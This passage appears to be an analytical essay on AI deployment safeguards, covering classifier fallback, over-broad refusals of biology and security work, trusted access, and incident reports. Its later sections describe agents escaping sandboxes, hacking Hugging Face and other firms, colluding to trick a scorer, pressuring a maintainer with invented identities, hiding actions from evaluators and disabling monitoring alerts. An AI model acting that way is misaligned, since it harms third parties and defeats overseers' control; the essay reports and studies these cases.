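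OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. Critical models need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built those safeguards. Jan Leike would count this delay as a time-to-deployment tax.

Users can't tell from a developer's thresholds alone which uses it will restrict. Anthropic restricted biology research on Fable 5 even though it thought the model was below the CB-2 threshold. That was a reasonable precaution, because the judgement was close and could easily have been wrong.

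### From a flagged request to a weaker model

A threshold applies to a whole model, so the developer still needs a way to separate dangerous requests from the rest. Fable 5's classifiers screen for four kinds: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, work on building advanced AI models, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes the screening for cyberattacks. Together with the rest of the system, it works in this order:

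1. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity.
2. A second AI model, which Anthropic has trained for this purpose, examines what the probe passes on. The two verdicts together decide whether to block the request.
3. In Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model answers the blocked request, and the user sees a notice. This is the fallback. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.
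4. People who need the restricted abilities for legitimate work can apply for trusted access. If the developer approves them, they get a version with some of the classifiers switched off.

The first two steps save computing power because the expensive classifier reads only part of the traffic. Suppose the probe adds 0.5% to the cost of running the model and the classifier would add 20% if it read everything (both figures are invented). If the probe sends 5% of traffic to the classifier, the total overhead is 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.5%. On these figures, the overhead would be far below Leike's 10% tax, and most of the loss would come from harmless work that the system blocks.

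Anthropic made the biology classifiers broad because some biology research is dual use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful ends, and the request alone is often not enough to distinguish them. For example, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Without any special training for the task, the model did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It said it was accepting overly broad safeguards so that it could release Fable 5 sooner.

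Fallback limits marginal risk in a simple way. If Opus 4.8 answers every dangerous request, Fable 5 gives an attacker little that Opus 4.8 didn't already provide. It also wastes less than a refusal. Let f be the share of a user's requests that the classifiers flag, and let a and b be the value of an answer from the new and the old model. Then:

average value with fallback = (1 − f) × a + f × b

With refusals, b is zero. In an invented example, the new model's answers are worth 100 to both a programmer and a biologist. The old model's answers are worth 80 to the programmer but only 50 to the biologist, whose work is harder for that model.

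| User | Requests flagged | Average value with fallback | Average value with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 1% | 99.8 | 99 |
| Biologist | 90% | 55 | 10 |

If one user in 50 is a biologist and the rest are programmers, fallback lowers the average value by only about 1%, even though it lowers the value for biologists by 45%.

### The average cost was small

Measurements from Fable 5's first days look much like this example. According to Anthropic's own early figure, fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions. Independent testers also found a small average effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results.

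Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index of ten tests, mostly on science questions. Fable 5 still came first with Opus 4.8's answers included in its score. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, found that Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's index when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure.

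On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback, which put it in second place, and 55.56% without it, which put it in 94th. The gap of about 38 points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. A student using Anthropic's app might therefore lose very little on such questions, but a company that hadn't set up fallback would get no answer to more than a third of them.

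The safeguards also affected Fable 5's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs for agents, where the evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of tasks. Some runs began with Fable 5 and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. On the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On all tasks, it succeeded 22.0% of the time, two points behind. The safeguards seem to have widened the gap with GPT-5.5 by about one point. They probably lowered its success rate by more than that compared with Fable 5 without safeguards, but nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could measure this, because Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available.

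These tests are a rough guide to the effect on users. Some exaggerate it because academic science questions make up a larger share of the test than of most people's work. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so each result applies only to the system as it was when tested.

Some safeguards affected every user, including people who never triggered a classifier. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their requests and answers for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its official evaluation because this data retention would have exposed its secret questions. A law firm or hospital may have had the same concern about safe work that involved confidential documents.

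### Biologists and security workers paid most of it

Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. For people in those fields, the loss depends on how much better Fable 5 is than the model they fall back to.

In biology, the difference seems large. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. The company also says that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its experts' drug design work about tenfold. Anthropic ran both tests on its own product, and an 80% preference doesn't show how much more useful the preferred hypotheses were. Still, a biologist sent back to Opus 4.8 lost the abilities that Anthropic advertised most strongly to biologists.

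The classifiers also blocked ordinary biology questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unofficial test by seconds0, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of them about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 of the 15 questions on virology and none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, economics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

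This is weak evidence about exact rates because the test used only the first 15 questions in each subject, not a random sample, and one program at one moment. But blocking 15 out of 15 would be very unlikely if the true rate were low, and the pattern fits Anthropic's statement that most biology requests would fall back.

How much security workers lose depends on the task. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 compares the unrestricted Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5, a less capable model that approved security workers can use with fewer restrictions. In a test of turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. In another test, which began with finding flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found one in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Defenders who use Opus 5 therefore lose little if they only want to find flaws,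 but much more if they have to prove that a flaw is dangerous by building an attack that exploits it.

Other companies' safeguards also affected cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across the leading models.

Restricting Fable 5 therefore made it only slightly less useful on average, though much less useful to biologists and security workers. This partly supports Gooen, because the developer confined most of the loss to a few fields. But within those fields, the classifiers blocked a lot of harmless work.

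Whether that was worthwhile depends on the alternative. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that Anthropic would never have given everyone the unrestricted model, so the realistic alternative was to use Opus for everything. Even a biologist loses nothing by that comparison, since Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms. This is a fair answer to people who want the safeguards removed at once, but a weaker one to a biologist who wants better classifiers, because thezvi also calls the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad and wants Anthropic to narrow it.

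### Why long jobs suffer more

The per-session rate understates the effect on agents because one question about a recipe counts the same as a day of programming. In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions, 95 last ten minutes each, five last eight hours each, and only the five long ones fall back. The fallback rate is 5%, but those five sessions account for 2,400 of the 3,350 minutes, or about 72%.

Longer sessions are more likely to trigger a classifier, just as longer jobs are more likely to include an irreversible action. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 4% for a job with 40 steps and 63% for one with 1,000. In practice, false alarms cluster by topic, so an agent working on a shopping website may never have one, while an agent working on hospital software may have several in an hour.

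An agent also reads much more than its user types. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check files, search results and the model's memory as well as the user's messages. One article about a virus among a hundred search results could trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user changes it back, and the same text may then trigger the classifiers again. If the switch happens ten minutes into an eight-hour job and nobody notices, the weaker model does nearly all the work.

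If a company has no fallback, the job may stop altogether. As seconds0 points out, when several agents work together, an error in one can halt the agent directing the others. The loss is especially large because Fable 5 is most useful on long jobs. According to Anthropic, the model's lead over Anthropic's other models grows with the length and complexity of the task.

Fallback rates per step, per hour of work and per completed job would measure these drawbacks better. For agents, the most useful figure would be the drop in the job success rate when the classifiers are on.

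### Limits that users couldn't see

At first, Anthropic handled requests about building advanced AI models differently from the other three kinds. It worried about helping other developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would secretly make it less effective, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original system card as quoted by thezvi.

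After an angry reaction, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and made these requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like the others. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be broader than a hidden one to be equally secure, and it produces more false positives. Anthropic said that it had made the wrong trade-off and apologised.

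By the measures in the previous sections, the hidden limits did little to reduce usefulness, since they affected very few requests. But they gave every user who works on AI a reason to distrust a bad answer. thezvi argues that a visible safeguard that triggered ten times as often would do less damage, because people whose requests were never limited may still worry that they were. Users also can't measure how much usefulness they lose to hidden limits, because a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was hard or the developer had interfered.

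Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also criticizes this safeguard for serving Anthropic's commercial interests. The biology classifiers cost the company sales, whereas limits on AI development hold back its competitors. Even if the safety concern was sincere, a company that profits from a restriction isn't well placed to judge alone whether it is necessary, and nobody else could check this restriction while it was hidden. Interconnects welcomed the reversal but said it did not fully restore trust.

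### Nineteen days without the model

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the launch. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* attributes this to a US government export-control directive. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) adds that the government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days. Neither site is a strong source for the government's reasons, but notices on Anthropic's launch page confirm the suspension and Fable 5's return.

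The suspension shows how much value can be lost when the authorities consider a safeguard too weak. A fallback takes away Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 for one session, while the suspension took it away for all of them. If sessions are equally valuable and 5% of them fall back, 19 days of suspension lose as much value as 19 / 0.05 = 380 days of fallback. A developer that expects governments to react this way has a commercial reason to make its classifiers stricter than its customers would like. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to protect important software.

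Anthropic added a classifier before it brought Fable 5 back. ThreatCluster reports that the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the method the researchers had found. Anthropic says it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. That shifted part of the burden from specialists to ordinary programmers, a much larger group. Since software engineering accounts for about half of what agents do with Claude, even a small rise in false alarms in coding can disrupt more work in total than a large rise in virology.

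### Fewer false alarms in later versions

Anthropic then made the safeguards more precise. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The company expected users to notice this mostly in everyday health questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, and in education.

An 85% cut leaves 15 of every 100 earlier fallbacks, and those may be the ones that hurt users most. Anthropic's help page still advises against using Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development. Blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users lose less with each fallback. But Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifiers block before the model has answered, to make attacks on the safeguards more expensive. A biologist who asks Fable 5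 a harmless question can therefore pay for the blocked request and again for the answer from Opus.

Fable 5.1, which followed on 1 September, makes a finer distinction in cybersecurity. It lets everyone search for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Because defenders normally have their own source code and attackers often don't, the change gives defenders back a useful ability and helps attackers less. Attackers can still search open-source software, however, and some defenders have to examine programs whose source code they can't get.

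Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less harmless defensive coding than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5. Two outside firms together sent more than 13,000 requests, and neither got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. As far as these tests show, Anthropic reduced false positives without making the safeguards noticeably weaker, which Shlegeris calls pushing out the frontier. The company paid the testers and measured the false positives itself, so independent repetitions of the earlier tests would be better evidence.

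According to the card, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and 0.34% with the one from its app. Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers, so it measures only over-refusal from training. The classifiers could still often block a biologist's harmless requests, even if the model itself never refused them.

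### How OpenAI restricts Astra

OpenAI made a similar division when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but won't create attacks. OpenAI first made the advanced cyber abilities available to a small group of testers and planned to offer them more widely through Daybreak, its trusted access programme.

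Astra's users can also lose time in work that has nothing to do with security. A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond its instructions, and stops it if necessary. OpenAI warns that this may interrupt legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but in a company's own software the task stops. Unlike Fable 5's classifiers, the monitor is meant to catch an agent that disobeys, which can happen during harmless work, so OpenAI can't limit it to dangerous subjects.

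OpenAI has published some figures on what trusted access restores. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards from general models for approved defenders. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested them on requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

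| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference, because the model's training still led it to refuse. A trusted access programme that switches off only the classifiers may therefore give its users much less than they expect. The test used the kinds of request that OpenAI most wants to restrict, so it provides little evidence about the ordinary defensive work that the company recommends Daybreak Blue for.

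GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage comes largely from refusing fewer requests. It did better than Sol on some of OpenAI's skill tests, but worse on one that required finding and reporting flaws. For a security worker, the main drawback of the public version is therefore that it refuses some requests. OpenAI's internal test doesn't measure how often such requests come up in a working week.

### Who gets trusted access

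If trusted access worked perfectly, every legitimate biologist and defender would get the full model, and society would lose very little by restricting it. In practice the developer has to decide whom to trust, and large organisations have an advantage because they are easier to verify and can spread the work of applying over many employees. A 20-hour application works out to six minutes per person at a company with 200 security staff, but takes a freelancer half a working week.

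Anthropic's first choices about access fit this worry. It first gave Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, which defend widely used software and infrastructure, and it planned to admit a small number of researchers to the biology programme. A PhD student at a little-known university or a volunteer maintaining a small open-source program had no way to apply for access in the first weeks.

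The later programmes are more open. OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations in both levels of Daybreak, subject to identity checks, monitoring and a legal declaration that their work is authorised. Individuals also have to use a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account harder to steal. Anthropic now says vetted individuals can get Mythos 5.1. Individuals who apply may still be turned down, however. Approval rates and waiting times by size of organisation would show how serious the disadvantage is.

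Wider access also raises the risk of misuse, because an attacker could steal any approved account or a dishonest employee could misuse it. If each account has a one in 10,000 chance per year of falling into the wrong hands (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 1% with 100 accounts and about 63% with 10,000. A developer can reduce this risk by giving each group only the access it needs. Anthropic planned to do this for biologists by removing the biology classifiers for them but keeping the ones for cyberattacks.

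### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers, fallback and identity checks don't work for open-weight models, because they run on the developer's servers and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Users can also train away the model's refusals. If someone finds a weakness, the developer can't withdraw the model for 19 days and add a classifier.

The developer of an open model can still create tiers by publishing a weaker model and keeping a stronger one on its own servers. It could also leave dangerous biology out of the training data, so that anyone who removed the model's safeguards would get less dangerous knowledge from it. That would make the model worse for every biologist, and the developer would have to train a second model to give legitimate biologists a version that includes the missing material.

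Interconnects finds open models attractive mainly because developers can't control them. It sees Anthropic's restrictions as a reason to build more open models, which users could trust, modify and control without depending on one company's judgement. A biologist whose request Fable 5 refuses could run an open model in her own laboratory, but so could someone who wants to make a weapon. Interconnects writes mostly about trust and power, and says little about how to prevent such misuse.

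Open models also limit how long a restriction on a closed model is worthwhile. Suppose an open model matches Mythos 5 in biology nine months after its release (again an invented figure). For those nine months, Fable 5's classifiers keep attackers from an ability they can't easily get elsewhere. After that, attackers can use the open model, so the classifiers prevent much less harm but still block as many harmless requests. This is one reason Anthropic also tries to stop distillation, which could help others produce such a model sooner.

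## Whether uses judged safe turn out to be safe

Classifiers and trusted access leave most uses of a model unrestricted, so they protect people only if those uses really are low-risk. A developer can get this wrong in at least four ways. It can misjudge what an AI can access. It can overlook a harm that is very unlikely in any one conversation but adds up across a billion users. It can separately approve requests that together make up a dangerous project. And it can allow many uses that are each acceptable but together harm society.

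People who think most useful deployments are low-risk can reply that a firm that misjudges a deployment's risk should sort its deployments better. If using AI for payments turns out to be riskier than the firm thought, it should move that use to a stricter tier, but its spelling corrector is as safe as before. This reply is convincing when someone can find the mistake in time and knows which deployments to move.

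### Tests that reached real organisations

During 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents had broken out of tests, or had acted against real people from inside them. The most serious known case began when OpenAI tested how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and could install software only through an internal company server. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation instead.

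In July the agents reached the internet through that server and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its server processes, obtained credentials for its internal systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports.

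*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside investigators learned during six days at OpenAI. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it, and their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

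Five other cases appear in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), AISI's *Incident Report* and Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026):

| Case | Setting | Why people expected no outside harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Hacking exercises run with Irregular, a testing firm | Both firms believed the agents had no internet access | Agents broke into three organisations, reached several hundred rows of data at one, and published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems |
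| Google, May | Hacking test run by Irregular | Associated Press gives no reason | Gemini broke into three companies |
| Australia's Medicare, June | An OpenAI agent, whose task Associated Press doesn't report | Associated Press gives no reason | The agent got into a portal for health statistics; the government said it saw no personal data |
| AISI, July | Hacking test with open internet access | AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs; AISI found no resulting harm |
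| Meta, disclosed in August | Hacking test run by Irregular | The test wasn't meant to allow internet access, but a misconfiguration did | The model broke into one company |

The AISI case did no known damage mainly because people were careful. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Anthropic later found that it was very hard to get Mythos 5 to abandon the attack, even after telling it that the developers were real.

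The rate of such behaviour can vary widely between settings. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about 21%. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own tests and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 96% chance of finding no break-ins. By the time Anthropic published its review, it had reached two of the three organisations its agents had broken into, and neither had detected the activity.

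These cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary deployments cause harm. Most of them were hacking tests, and the testers had often removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI repeated its test with the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products, and found that the model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven might still have done a lot of damage, since one agent designed the method that hundreds of others copied within hours.

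OpenAI calls this finding preliminary, and the outside investigators didn't assess its safeguards. Anthropic also says its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both claims are plausible because the classifiers are designed to detect this kind of activity, but both companies benefit if people believe them.

### Trouble during ordinary tasks

A few incidents are more relevant to everyday use because they began with routine tasks. On 8 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it couldn't access. No outsider had planted instructions for it (a prompt injection), yet it tried to reach the internet by attacking the company's software server. The attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded.

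Another case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the small models that usually get fewer controls. Anthropic had it invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and in July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it.

In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents from June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that one began as a search for public information. The model got into an organisation's internal system, made changes, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't report any of this to its evaluators. In another, a model took hospital-bed data from a government website after the site blocked its request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but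 took months to discover or disclose them.

One of the four cases was less serious than it sounds. A model spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, but according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, the wallet held test tokens with no market value. However, the model left the spending out of its final summary, and an agent that hides such actions could do serious damage with real money.

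All these agents were still in training or testing, and there is less evidence from customers. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that several developers said GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. The entry is an automatic summary of press reports and gives no rate of such deletions, but it describes direct harm to paying users in software development, the field that uses agents most.

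One reason harmless tasks can go wrong is that some are impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's hacking test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked on a task. A user who asks an agent to complete a spreadsheet usually doesn't know if a file is missing, so the task can become riskier after someone has judged it safe.

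OpenAI's training had made this worse. Agents were sometimes rewarded for shortcuts that the automatic grader failed to detect, which taught them to look for more. In one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents probed forbidden systems more often as training went on.

### Sorting by access

Sorting deployments by what the agent could reach would have done better at preventing these incidents than sorting them by task. Sorting by task wouldn't have flagged the spreadsheet, the web pages or the search for public information as risky, but each of those agents had a route to systems it wasn't supposed to touch. This supports Gooen's idea of giving dangerous permissions to only a few agents. It also means that a hacking test can be a high-risk deployment even when the companies in it are invented, as Anthropic now accepts.

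But developers have to know what an agent can reach, and in the main cases they were wrong. Anthropic and Irregular each thought internet access was off. OpenAI's network rules blocked direct access, but the agents got around them through unreported flaws. A developer that sorts uses by access therefore has to check what the agent can reach, and assume that a capable agent may find access that the developer missed.

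A developer also has to act on warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, and they decided it could continue. After an outage in early July, the company closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A developer can correct a label only if someone is responsible for noticing that it's wrong and has the authority to stop the work.

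OpenAI has since tightened its isolation and monitoring, and it paused some training while it did so. The evidence is mixed on whether this is enough. California sued the company in November, alleging that an agent escaped a sandbox on 20 September, after the first improvements. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control isn't necessarily a successful attack.

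In October OpenAI disclosed that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts from a system that monitors the company's models, according to IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). Nobody outside the company was affected. But if agents can turn off monitoring, that is a serious problem for a developer that relies on it to find mislabelled deployments.

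The online catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. These counts don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many jobs went without incident. There is strong evidence that developers can misjudge how safe a setting is, but only weak evidence about how often this harms ordinary customers.

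### Distress among a billion users

Conversation with a chatbot seems to belong in the lowest tier, because the AI has no tools and the user can close the window. The harm it does in a week depends on three numbers:

people harmed = users × share who are vulnerable × share of those whom the AI makes worse off

OpenAI published estimates of the second number in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The last column applies the same rates to a billion:

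| Sign in a user's conversations that week | Share of users | Among 800 million | Among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,500,000 |

The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused these people's difficulties. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. The third number in the formula matters most, and nobody has measured it well. If ChatGPT made things worse for 1% of the 1.5 million people with signs of suicidal intent and better for 2%, it would harm 15,000 people a week and help 30,000. Its marginal risk would be negative overall, but few people would call harm to 15,000 vulnerable people negligible.

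The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI users* lists allegations from March to June 2025 that chatbots reinforced users' delusions and dangerous behaviour. Such reports of individual cases show how a conversation could do harm, but not how often it does or what would have happened without the chatbot.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's data to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships. If the rate were one in 2,000, a figure invented for illustration, a service with a billion conversations a day would have 500,000 severe cases daily. The study measured the potential for harm, and most of the people in these severe cases may not have been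 harmed.

Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others. If usefulness means what users value at the time, a chatbot that flatters a confused person can be useful while making that person worse off. Making the chatbot safer could then lower its ratings, which is a trade-off for a developer whose income depends on satisfied users. The trade-off may be smaller or absent if usefulness includes what those users would think a year later.

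Better sorting can help here if developers assess the risk of individual conversations as well as products. False alarms would again outnumber real cases. Among a billion users, if a detector caught 90% of those with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, 88% of the people it flagged would be false alarms. But a developer can respond to a flag by having the model answer more carefully and mention a helpline, which burdens a wrongly flagged user very little.

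Developers can also improve the answers. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and found that it behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI set the standard and ran the test itself, and 9% is still a lot of bad answers if real conversations are as hard. But the company didn't have to withdraw the chatbot from anyone to make this improvement. It was wrong to call ordinary conversation risk-free, though most of it may still be low-risk.

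### Persuasion

Conversation can also harm people who are well, by changing what they believe or do. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers, because people often agree in surveys with claims they wouldn't give money to support.

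Yudkowsky and Soares imagined an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. An AI that outperforms a canvasser is far short of that, since most people say no to canvassers. But a small effect can matter when the same system talks to many people. If 20 million voters discussed an election with a biased chatbot and it changed one vote in 200, it would change 100,000 votes (again, the figures are invented). A human campaign would need a great many skilled canvassers to have that many conversations.

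People are probably easier to persuade in an experiment than outside one. Participants have agreed to take part and usually pay attention, whereas a voter can ignore a message or hear the other side an hour later. Rival campaigns can also use AI, and their effects may partly cancel out. The study is good evidence that AI can persuade people, but it doesn't measure how much harm this does in society.

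Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer or campaign that selects for persuasion may therefore unintentionally get more false claims.

It is hard to tell safe persuasive uses from harmful ones because the same skill can raise money for a hospital or for a fraudster. Most of the relevant facts are not in the text, including who is paying for the conversation, whether the user knows this, and whether the claims are true. A developer can ask a political campaign to identify itself and check some of its claims. It has much less information when an ordinary user asks for help with a persuasive letter, and most such letters are harmless.

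### Requests that are harmless one at a time

A filter that checks each request separately can approve every step of a dangerous project. Each answer may be in a textbook and become dangerous only through the person's plan for combining them, so the project's expected harm can be much greater than the sum of the risks its steps seem to carry. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people could also get harmful results by combining models that were each fairly safe on their own.

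Judging a user's whole history can reveal a risk that a single request doesn't. Suppose one user in a million is planning something dangerous, and every such user asks two particular questions. One harmless user in 1,000 asks each of them. Someone who asks one question then has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If harmless users ask the two questions independently, someone who asks both has about a 50% chance. That would justify a closer look, even though neither question alone would justify a refusal.

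But people's interests are related, so a biology student who asks the first question is much more likely than other people to ask the second. If one in ten harmless people who ask the first also ask the second, someone who asks both has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Looking at whole histories helps most when legitimate work rarely involves the dangerous combination of questions. It also shifts more of the false alarms onto specialists, whom the classifiers already block most often.

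It also reduces privacy, because the developer has to keep and examine what people write. Anthropic, for example, stores Fable 5 conversations for 30 days. A developer also can't see what a person does with another company's model or with one running on the person's own computer.

There is fairly good evidence that harmless-looking requests can serve a dangerous project. Public evidence that this has led to a major catastrophe is lacking, although a successful evasion would be hard for outsiders to detect. Sorting requests better can slow such a project and make it more likely to attract attention, but it can't guarantee that every harmless-looking request is harmless.

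### Harm from many acceptable uses

In each of the three failures above, somebody could in principle identify the deployment as dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that could arise even if every AI obeyed and nobody misused one. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests.

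A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of the revenue came instead from a few highly automated companies, the government would depend more on those companies and less on its voters. The companies could use their influence to weaken the laws that protect people's jobs or political power, which would make further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues think these effects could reinforce each other until people permanently lost control over their future.

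Suppose a society hands over to AI 3% of the decisions that people still make, and does this 50 times. Each change might save money and pass an honest risk assessment. But afterwards people would make only about 22% of the original decisions, since 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. Whether that is bad depends on which decisions they keep. Handing over bus scheduling matters much less than handing over the choice of judges.

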